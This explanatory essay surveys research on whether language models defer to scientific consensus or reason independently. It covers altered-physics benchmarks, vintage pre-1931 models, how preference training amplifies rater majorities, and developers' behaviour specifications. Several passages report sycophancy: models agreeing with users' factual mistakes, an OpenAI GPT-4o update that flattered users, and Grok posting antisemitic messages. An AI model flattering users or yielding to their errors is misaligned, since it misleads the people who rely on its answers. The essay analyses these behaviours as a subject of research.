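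Watch-and-wait is different because whether patients do as well without surgery is a question of fact. A model could show independent judgement here by reaching the 2025 conclusion from the studies alone, despite the contrary advice in the 2021 guideline.

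## Tests of whether models can reach conclusions that their training opposes

With famous scientific disputes, as with revised guidelines, a model may already have learned the answer. If someone asks a current model whether geologists in 1915 should have believed Wegener, the model has already been trained on evidence that the continents move. This problem, called hindsight leakage, spoils a test of how the model would have judged the dispute at the time.

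*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that a modern model told to act as if its training had ended earlier may still use later knowledge, especially when the connection to the question is indirect. For example, a model playing a geologist of 1915 might never mention plate tectonics but still be too skeptical of sunken land bridges. It could also overcompensate and dismiss continental drift more firmly than real geologists did. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompts of this kind make leading models write convincingly as people from the past.

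Researchers have made up laws of physics, trained models only on old text, and asked models for ideas that nobody has published.

### Gravity with a different exponent

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes Synthetic Universes, a set of paired simulations that look alike but follow different laws. One gravity simulation follows Newton's inverse-square law, so doubling the distance divides the force by 4. The other uses an exponent of 2.3 instead of 2, so doubling the distance divides the force by about 4.9. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run its own calculations, gets a table of measurements with neutral variable names and has to report the law. Chauhan separately checks whether the reported law predicts motion the agent hasn't seen and whether it has the right form.

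Chauhan planned 60 runs but had graded only 22 when the paper appeared in September 2026. Of these, 20 used altered laws:

| Task | Familiar law | Altered law | Predictions passed | Law recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Exponent of 2 | Exponent of 2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Exponent of 1 | Exponent of 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | Exponent of 1 | Exponent of 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
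| Pendulum | Standard | Extra force on wide swings | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two tasks with design problems | – | – | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Only two of the 20 runs succeeded on both measures. In the gravity runs, the agent usually found the right exponent but predicted the motion poorly, probably because small errors built up over many orbits. In the drag runs, it usually predicted the motion well but found the wrong law, because drag slows everything down and different laws then predict similar motion.

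One drag run looks like a clear case of an agent choosing a familiar law over the evidence. When the agent let the exponent vary, the best fit was about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6. The agent then reported the familiar linear law, with an exponent of 1, because that law was simpler.

Preferring a simpler law can be reasonable, though. Suppose someone starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of linear drag, and each independent measurement is 1.2 times as likely under the altered law. The altered law becomes more probable only after 26 measurements. Chauhan had not finished checking whether the agent's data were good enough to tell the laws apart.

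The bigger problem is that there were only two complete control runs, in which the familiar law was correct. The agent succeeded in both. But two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 34%, and five out of 20 are compatible with a rate as high as 47%. The results therefore don't establish that prior belief had any effect, and Chauhan doesn't claim that they do.

The gravity runs even suggest that an agent can abandon a very familiar law. In one run, the agent rejected Newton's exponent because the orbit's closest point moved with each revolution, which doesn't happen under an exact inverse-square law. But this movement was hard to miss. With an exponent of 2.3, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit moves by about 70 degrees per revolution, while the part of Mercury's movement that Newton's law can't explain is only about a tenth of an arcsecond.

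The astronomer Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury's orbit in 1894 by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to about 2.00000016. The change didn't fit the Moon's orbit, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without it. In a simulation with an altered law, the familiar law is always wrong, but a scientist who finds a discrepancy in the real world can't assume that it is.

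### Choosing an unfamiliar law and thinking of one

In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of original and altered laws. They used 20 classic laws and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026, and gave nine models four observations of each law. In some tests, the models also received a formula that combined the original and altered versions, and only had to work out which one applied. The table shows how often five of the models recovered the exact law.

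| Model | Classic, both versions supplied: original / altered | Classic, neither supplied: original / altered | New, neither supplied: original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% / 88.3% | 66.7% / 0% | 20.8% / 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% / 96.7% | 65.0% / 0% | 20.8% / 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 63.3% / 0% | 19.4% / 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% / 40.0% | 55.0% / 0% | 18.1% / 11.1% |
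| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% / 48.3% | 53.3% / 0% | 12.5% / 9.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that knowing the familiar law hinders models when the law has changed. The best evidence comes from the weaker models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which identified the original laws 90% of the time but the altered ones only 40%, even though it was given both versions. The three strongest models identified the altered laws about as often as the originals, so they followed the evidence once they were given the right hypothesis.

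The zeros are less informative than they look, because many formulas fit any four observations and even a perfect reasoner often couldn't identify the altered law. Knowing the textbook helps with the original laws because it rules out most of the alternatives. The models also did roughly half as well on altered versions of the 2026 laws as on the originals, which they probably couldn't have memorised, so part of the difference seems to come from altered laws being odder than real ones.

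The scoring was also strict, because a formula that predicted well could still fail if it didn't match the exact law. Given eight observations, GPT-6 Astra predicted the altered 2026 laws within the allowed error 65.3% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that strong models tend to fit a polynomial (a sum of powers) rather than look for a physical explanation.

Models can find unfamiliar laws more often when they run enough experiments of their own. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 108 altered laws, each in three experimental set-ups. A typical alteration changed a square to a cube. GPT-5 found the right form in 72.9% of the 324 tasks, but only 29.9% of those that combined the hardest laws with the most complicated set-up. Models that didn't reason before answering scored below 10% overall.

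A tool for running code helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones worse. GPT-5's score fell to 69.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 48.3% to 37.6%. Zheng and colleagues think that strong models used the tool to refine an adequate formula instead of looking for a better one. However, NewtonBench has no unaltered laws for comparison, so it can't show how much the familiar laws hindered the models.

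In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested models in 22 simulated worlds and told them outright that the laws might differ from those of our universe. The worlds included hidden particles and forces that change over time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately but solved fewer worlds, and its explanations hardly improved after four rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers.

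Ríos-García and colleagues analyzed AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records of their reasoning, and revised a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26%. This happened even when the agents reached the right answer.

Simulated physics is still very different from a scientific dispute. A model can report an exponent of 2.3 for gravity in a simulation while being certain that real gravity follows Newton's inverse-square law, so it doesn't have to conclude that any physicist is wrong.

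### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date. One of the largest is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion words and word fragments of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The smaller *GPT-1905* has 3.3 billion parameters. Its training text stops just before Einstein published special relativity, and includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not the photon.

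Talkie's 1930 cutoff is well suited to testing its answers about Wegener's theory of continental drift. By then, geologists had argued about drift for 15 years and Holmes had proposed a mechanism, but the decisive magnetic evidence was still more than 20 years away.

So far, Levine and colleagues have mostly measured talkie's knowledge. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated the probability it assigned to each. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s. They also compared it with a model of the same design trained on modern web text. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved talkie's overall disadvantage.

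Levine and colleagues only propose testing whether vintage models, which are trained on text from before a cutoff date, can make later discoveries. They suggest inventions such as the helicopter, and mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Gizmodo noted that talkie hadn't answered his question.

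If talkie failed such a test, the reason might be that it is too weak. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write programs. The models solved only a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. A model at that level is unlikely to derive general relativity, even if it doesn't defer to scientific consensus.

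Bad scans of old books make this worse. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, although simple cleaning raised the figure to 70%. Better transcription software exists, but it sometimes adds modern facts to the old text.

If a vintage model passed such a test, researchers would have to rule out that later text had leaked into its training data. Despite a filter, talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers of GPT-1900, a related model, acknowledge in the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard version includes some later text, and offer a stricter one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by testing several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can accurately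 describe events from after its cutoff, its training data must include later text. But a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove that the data is clean, because the answer could come from a modern history book.

Training a vintage model to hold a conversation can also add modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern chatbot. Claude scored how well talkie followed instructions, not its conclusions about geology, but an experimenter would still want to test the version without this training.

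Levine and colleagues report no test of how talkie rates dissenting scientific claims from the period its training text covers. That would be an easier task than rediscovering relativity. An experimenter could ask it how likely continental drift is, and ask the same about Rosenow's failed claim that streptococci cause ulcers. The training text is only in English, which complicates the question about drift, because Wegener wrote in German and the text would have covered his theory mostly through translations and English-speaking critics.

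### Ideas that nobody has published

Asking a model for new ideas avoids hindsight leakage, because it has no known outcome to remember. But someone then has to judge the ideas without knowing which are right.

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints (papers released before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses. These scientists probably knew the most about the questions in their papers. AI models received each paper's background and puzzle, but not its hypotheses, and proposed their own. 6,749 scientists rated ideas from 26 models on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them.

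Models that reasoned before answering generated a wider range of ideas than those that didn't. But every model generated null hypotheses, that something has no effect, less often than the scientists did. Models that rarely generate them are unlikely to prompt the trials that lead to medical reversals, such as the one on compression stockings. Scientists seldom publish null results, so the models probably learned this pattern from the literature.

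Bao and colleagues also found that the share of medical and social science papers reporting no null results had been falling for years, then rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing fits their theory that AI is suppressing null results, but many other things changed in science after the pandemic.

The scientists' ratings are good evidence of what working scientists find useful, but they can't show whether the models had any important unorthodox ideas. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. If a model had proposed in 1983 that bacteria cause ulcers, most gastroenterologists would probably have given the idea a low score.

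Producing more unfamiliar ideas would also mean producing more false ones. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) study facts that appear only once in the training text. If many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that it has missed. A calibrated model trained on such text should therefore give more probability to statements it has never seen. Some of these will be discoveries, and others will be errors:

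discoveries per false idea = g / (1 − g)

Here g is the average chance that one of the model's plausible new ideas is true. If g is 50%, the model produces one discovery for each false idea, and if g is 10%, it produces one for every nine false ideas.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA. Models that saw more facts that appeared only once in training made more discoveries, meaning that they reproduced more answers from later data they hadn't seen. But these discoveries were new examples of familiar kinds of things, and they didn't contradict anything in the training text.

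### Whether AI reviewers mark down unorthodox work

Reviewers also need to be able to recognise a good unorthodox idea. Bao and colleagues had three models rate ideas that the scientists had rated, using the same scale. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, and the models gave most ideas similar scores, a little above the middle of the scale. When the models chose the more novel of two ideas, the best one agreed with the scientist only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

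A model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings did much better, agreeing with biologists about novelty 69% of the time. For comparison, human reviewers of conference papers agreed with each other 61% of the time. But training a model to predict scientists' preferences would also train it to give low ratings to ideas they dislike, including unpopular ideas that are right.

The study compared ideas, not finished papers that challenge or support a consensus, so none of this shows that AI reviewers mark down unorthodox work in particular. Giving nearly everything a similar score would lower the score of a brilliant dissent and raise that of a bad one.

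A direct test could copy an experiment on human reviewers. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of a manuscript with the same methods but different results. They rated the methods as worse when the results went against their own views. An experimenter could send AI reviewers manuscripts that vary both in whether the conclusion supports the consensus and in how good the methods are. Bayes' rule justifies some extra scrutiny of a surprising result when a reviewer is judging whether the conclusion is true, but the surprise shouldn't change the score for the study's design.

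### Wolf's doubts and the mathematics of 2026

In *The Einstein AI model*, published in March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that current methods would produce "yes-men on servers" rather than Einsteins. Wolf had been an excellent student but found research hard because it meant questioning what he had learned. He says AI developers are making the same kind of student because they test models on hard questions with known answers, while a scientific revolution needs someone to ask whether all the textbooks are wrong. He made the same case to Fortune (2025) that June.

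In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that models have learned to find patterns and are rapidly learning to prove things, but lack a way of producing new explanatory hypotheses, particularly when data are scarce. The SciGame results fit this fairly well, since the strongest models could choose an altered law but couldn't come up with one from four observations. People might have failed that test too, though.

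Part of Wolf's essay is now out of date. He wrote that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that leading models contributed to two major results in mathematics in 2026. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when one set of polynomials can undo another. The other constructs a flow that breaks down after a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

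Neither result seems to have overturned a firm consensus. Nobody had a compelling reason to believe the Jacobian conjecture, and some specialists suspected that it failed for large numbers of variables. Terence Tao had already shown that a modified version of the fluid equations can break down, and the official prize for that problem could be won with either answer. The models achieved something great by helping to settle these questions, but they weren't dissenting from mathematicians, who regarded both questions as open.

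Mathematics is also a poor test of deference because anyone with the skill can check a counterexample, so expert opinion is no reason to reject it. In 1915, Wegener had no evidence for continental drift that was as decisive.

Wolf anticipated results like these in a postscript, where he predicted that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians. He said this wouldn't count as a breakthrough like Einstein's, because he thinks the equivalent in Go would be inventing the game, not playing a brilliant move. This standard is coherent, but we can learn little from models' failure to meet it so far, because nearly every human scientist fails it too. Wolf himself estimates that millions of scientists produce only one or two such breakthroughs a year.

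His main historical example is also weaker than it looks. He says Copernicus contradicted everything in his "training dataset" by putting the Sun at the centre, but the Greek astronomer Aristarchus had proposed this some 1,800 years earlier, and Copernicus knew about him. A model's training text also contains many minority views, so the model may be able to reach an unorthodox conclusion by giving more weight to one of them.

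### The missing test of vindicated dissent

None of these studies directly tests whether a model would recognise that a dissenting view was correct before the experts did. A direct test would need to give the model the evidence available at the time and keep the outcome out of its training data. It would also need to include dissenting views that turned out to be wrong, so that a model couldn't pass by always siding with the dissenters.

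Wolf suggests testing models on recent discoveries that shouldn't be in their training data. Watch-and-wait would suit a model whose training ended before the 2025 guideline. Researchers could also record models' answers to disputes that are still open and score them once the evidence is in. That would rule out hindsight leakage completely, but for a theory like Wegener's the evidence might take 50 years to arrive.

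## How training and developers' instructions shape deference

Tests of a finished model can show that it defers to experts or gives in to users, but not which stage of training caused this. Comparing the model before and after a stage is more informative. Few such comparisons involve science, so explanations of why models defer still rely heavily on inference.

### Pretraining

During pretraining, a model does best by matching what people write. Suppose 95% of the passages that answer a question about the cause of ulcers blame acid and 5% blame bacteria. A perfect predictor would give acid a 95% probability, regardless of how good the evidence was. Such probabilities would be calibrated about medicine only if answers given by 95% of passages were correct 95% of the time.

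Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that scientific publishing makes this worse because journals favour positive results and ideas that fit the prevailing theory. They cite a 2016 study in which researchers trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make new compounds. The model then picked better conditions for making other compounds than experienced chemists did.

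Repetition doesn't explain everything a model prefers, though. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. But their most frequent answer was the category's most common word in ordinary text for only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but when asked for a vegetable, the models said "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers.

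This test counted every use of a word, including recipes that mention potatoes without presenting them as a typical vegetable. Parikh didn't measure how often people give a particular answer to a particular question, which is what matters for a scientific claim. Models probably learn a consensus partly through repetition, but the evidence for this is indirect.

### Example answers

Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. In theory, the model learns to reproduce the mix of answers in the examples, so if 70% gave one answer and 30% another, it would give them in the same proportions. Fine-tuning would therefore narrow the range of a model's answers only if the examples were less varied than the text it had already learned from. That could easily happen if every example about ulcers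 gave the textbook explanation.

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so Parikh could see when the answers became more alike. The table shows how often each copy gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
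| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in all three. Part of that difference came from the model learning to answer questions, since a pretrained model only continues text. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the models gave to a short list of common answers. After pretraining alone, the models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share in the largest model, but it made the model favour those answers more strongly.

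There is no correct tree to name, so a model that says "oak" isn't deferring to anyone. But the result suggests that people are too quick to blame preference training for all the ways models sound alike.

### What raters and judges reward

Raters in preference training often compare answers on subjects they don't know well. Like Goldman's novice, they may have to go by signs of reliability. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters perceived fewer factual errors in answers written more assertively. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined datasets used for preference training and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Both tendencies would favour a flat statement of the consensus over a qualified one, but they would also favour a flat statement of a fringe theory.

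Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, see a case for replacing human raters with written rules or models, which might avoid people's biases. But models used as judges are biased too. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, tested for such biases by having seven small open models judge pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. A larger model rewrote the wrong answer to appeal to a suspected bias while keeping it wrong. On average, the judges then chose the wrong answer 6.9 percentage points more often.

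Lai and colleagues' starting list of biases included authority bias, which includes favouring phrases such as "studies show" and "experts believe" whatever the quality of the argument. When they started instead from a list of only social biases, such as gender stereotypes, they found authority bias again in Qwen2.5-7B. The 6.9 points is an average over many biases, so it doesn't show how much authoritative wording contributes. They also count a bias as confirmed if errors rise at all. In one case errors rose only from 36.7% to 37.1%, which could easily be chance.

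Among the judges, the method found a preference for familiar solutions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but a preference for novel ones in Mistral 7B. A developer who used one of these models as a judge could therefore unintentionally push answers towards or away from convention.

### How preference training amplifies a majority

Preference training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. In RLHF, the developer trains a scoring model so that the gap between the two scores reflects this split:

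score of A − score of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times a standard measure of the distance between the two models (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add to 1. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

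trained odds of A = starting odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting model is evenly split, the starting odds are 1, so the trained odds equal the second factor. With p = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the trained odds are (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4, or a probability of 84%. With β = 0.1, they are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800, or a probability of more than 99.9%.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result for both RLHF and DPO. In their Proposition 3.1, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). Dividing one answer's probability by the other's gives the formula above. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a model that started evenly split would give answer A after training.

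| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table gives the end points of ideal training, but real training usually stops earlier. The scoring model also has to estimate how raters would split, often from a single rater's choice. Real models should therefore be less extreme than those end points.

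The formula also describes how often a model gives an answer, not how confident the answer sounds. If most raters in 1983 had preferred "acid does the damage, but nobody knows why ulcers come back" to "acid causes ulcers", training would have made the more careful answer more common. Preference training makes a model overstate the consensus only if raters like overstatement, and the studies of assertive and uncertain answers suggest that they often do.

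Parikh's results may still fit the theory, even though DPO and reinforcement learning changed the models' answers little. Raters seldom have reason to prefer one tree to another, and if they split evenly, the formula predicts no change. Parikh also cites research that used a different measure and traced the loss of variety within a model to preference training. The training stage that most narrows a model's answers probably depends on the kind of answer.

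### When most raters are wrong

Amplifying a majority can be good. In one widely used set of comparisons, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement may be random error. If each rater has a 70% chance of preferring the true answer, following the majority removes most of the mistakes, as in Condorcet's theorem.

Training can amplify mistakes that most raters share. If raters split 70 to 30 on each of 100 questions, a model trained with β = 0.1 would give the majority's answer to each one more than 99.9% of the time. If the majority is right on 80 of the questions, the model would almost always give the wrong answer on the other 20. Doctors rating answers about ulcers in 1983 would have learned from the same textbooks, so hiring more of them would have done little to correct the mistakes they shared.

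Slocum and colleagues propose a method that separately controls two effects of the penalty, keeping the model close to its starting point and keeping its answers varied. With the right setting, the model reproduces the raters' split, apart from the influence of the starting model. That seems right for matters of taste but strange for facts. If 30% of raters believed that vaccines cause autism, a model that reproduced the split would give that answer to about three users in ten. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a setting between standard training and full proportionality.

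### Losing the minority view

With β = 0.1, an answer that 30% of raters prefer would appear about once in 4,800 replies. That might not matter much if users could still get it by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users could, using everyday decisions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side.

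With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the training data. They did the same on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. As training continued, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when told to argue from the other side. RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini had similar effects.

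Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the other side's view, and refusal explained only a small share. Further training on recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability without greatly changing which side the models favoured by default. The models kept the ability to argue for the other side in their own words longer than the ability to pick its answer from a list.

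These were questions about values, and the training was deliberately one-sided. If the effect carries over to science, a model trained only to state the consensus might become worse at explaining what dissenters claim and what evidence would support them. In 1984, such a model might have explained the case that bacteria cause ulcers poorly, even to someone who asked for it.

### The pull towards the user

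Preference training can also make a model agree with its user against the consensus. Shapira and colleagues analysed this with a version of the same formula. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available scoring models.

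Replies that agreed with the user's mistake got higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the model agree with mistakes more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and correct them more often on the rest. Overall, a model agreed with users' mistakes more after full preference training than before it.

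Training should do less harm on questions the model already knows well than on those where it is unsure. Suppose 55% of raters prefer agreement and β is 0.1, so that training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4. A model that would have agreed 1% of the time then agrees 7% of the time, while one that would have agreed 30% of the time then agrees 76% of the time.

The score depends on what the user has written, so the same training can favour the textbook answer when the user expresses no opinion and the user's answer when they do. This could plausibly explain why models state settled science and then abandon it when a user objects without giving a reason, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test scientific disputes.

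They also conjecture that raters reward agreement because some of them both write the questions and judge the answers, and a rater who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. If so, having different people write the questions and judge the answers should make models less sycophantic.

They propose subtracting points from replies that agree with a false belief, just enough to stop preference training from making agreement more common. But somebody has to decide which beliefs are false. That is easy for the causes of climate change, but in 1984 a developer would probably have relied on accepted medical opinion and penalised the model for agreeing with a user who correctly blamed bacteria for ulcers. A correction for sycophancy can therefore train a model to defer to experts.

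### Calibration before and after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after the later training. Slocum and colleagues found that DPO also made a small Mistral model less calibrated, both on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to each answer letter.

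The alternative method, which changes the usual penalty, reversed the decline. Models trained with slightly more emphasis on variety were more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO versions. This supports the theory that the usual penalty causes some of the overconfidence.

Users don't see the probability a model assigns to an answer letter, however. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that when models trained with human feedback stated their confidence in words or numbers, it was often better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Preference training may therefore damage a model's internal probabilities more than the confidence it states when asked.

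These tests also can't show whether a model overrates the consensus, because their right answers are almost always the accepted ones. A model that treated every textbook statement as certain would score very well, while one that allowed for textbook errors would look slightly underconfident.

### The effect on scientific hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues claim that preference training makes models worse at generating scientific hypotheses, because raters learned the same consensus that the literature contains. They asked 12 models from four companies to read 102 papers on materials science and biology and propose hypotheses that would extend the work. They then measured how varied the hypotheses were, using a standard metric that counts near-duplicates as less than one idea each.

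On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, while one hypothesis from each of ten models contained only 3.6. For biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. A scientist who consults several chatbots therefore gets much less variety than one would expect from the number of chatbots.

Preference training may not be why the models' suggestions were similar. The models learned from much of the same text, and each was responding to the same paper, which would also limit how much human scientists' suggestions differed. Bisht and colleagues didn't compare the models with humans or test any model before preference training. They measured similarity by converting text into numbers and comparing them, and Parikh cites a reanalysis of earlier work in which 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers counted as similar. Bisht and colleagues say only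 that the results are consistent with their explanation.

They also doubt that adding critics or other agents to a system will help much, because a critic can only choose among the ideas a model has already produced. Letting a model reason before it answers has had mixed effects. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses, but in Parikh's test, 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning switched on. Perhaps reasoning helps a model work through a scientific puzzle but usually makes it less likely to pick an unusual tree.

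Developers could also stop relying on raters where something else, such as a proof checker, can test the answer. Bisht and colleagues suggest training models in scientific simulators, which could reward a conclusion for predicting the results of an experiment. This would work best for questions that people already know how to simulate. It could not have revealed the cause of ulcers in 1983, for example, because nobody could simulate a stomach well enough.

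No one seems to have directly tested how a model's treatment of scientific dissent differs before and after preference training. The copies of OLMo that Parikh used would make such a test possible. A researcher could ask each copy how likely disputed claims are to be true, using both dissents that were vindicated and dissents that failed. The copies share the same pretraining, so they would have much the same information about how old disputes ended. Hindsight leakage would still affect their answers, but it would distort the comparison between copies less.

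### What developers and governments ask for

Developers also write down how they want models to treat experts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models and is used in their training. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to match the evidence, even when this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

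Expert opinion is usually better evidence than a model's own reading of a few papers, and the clause doesn't tell models to distrust it. The clause matters when an official position has fallen behind what researchers know, as when the WHO denied in March 2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. A model could then report the WHO's position accurately and still give airborne spread a substantial probability. How well this works depends on how well the model judges evidence, which models have often done poorly in tests. Anthropic also says it may give Claude more specific guidance on weighing search results of differing reliability, which could affect deference to sources more than the general principle does.

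OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists rules in the February 2025 version about taking an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty and avoiding sycophancy. Under the sycophancy rule, the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can override most of the guidelines.

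OpenAI asked its models to give each view on a contested topic attention in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it. The most widely accepted view usually has the strongest evidence, but in the late 1980s most doctors still accepted the acid theory of ulcers when good trials already supported treating the infection. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more, while Anthropic's gives priority to evidence.

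xAI publishes the standing instructions that it gives Grok along with each user's message. In May 2025, the version that replied to posts on X told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July, xAI's instructions also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that month after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

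The advice not to defer blindly is good, and Askell and colleagues would presumably agree. But an instruction to be extremely sceptical biases a model towards doubt before it has seen any evidence, whereas an instruction to match its confidence to the evidence does not. If official bodies are right about 95% of the claims they make confidently, a model that routinely gives those claims a 70% probability will be badly underconfident.

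President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires the models the US government buys to be "truth-seeking". They must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 for putting the order's principles into contracts.

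A well-calibrated model would easily meet this standard as written. But an agency has to decide whether a vendor has complied, and the agency may have its own official position on the scientific question. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal, so it has some reason to avoid contradicting the agency. The order doesn't require deference to the government, but enforcing it could encourage some.

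### Stated aims and measured behaviour

In April 2025, about two months after publishing its rule against sycophancy, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account, which attributed the flattery partly to giving short-term feedback too much weight in training. The training signal had conflicted with the written rule and had affected the model's behavior more.

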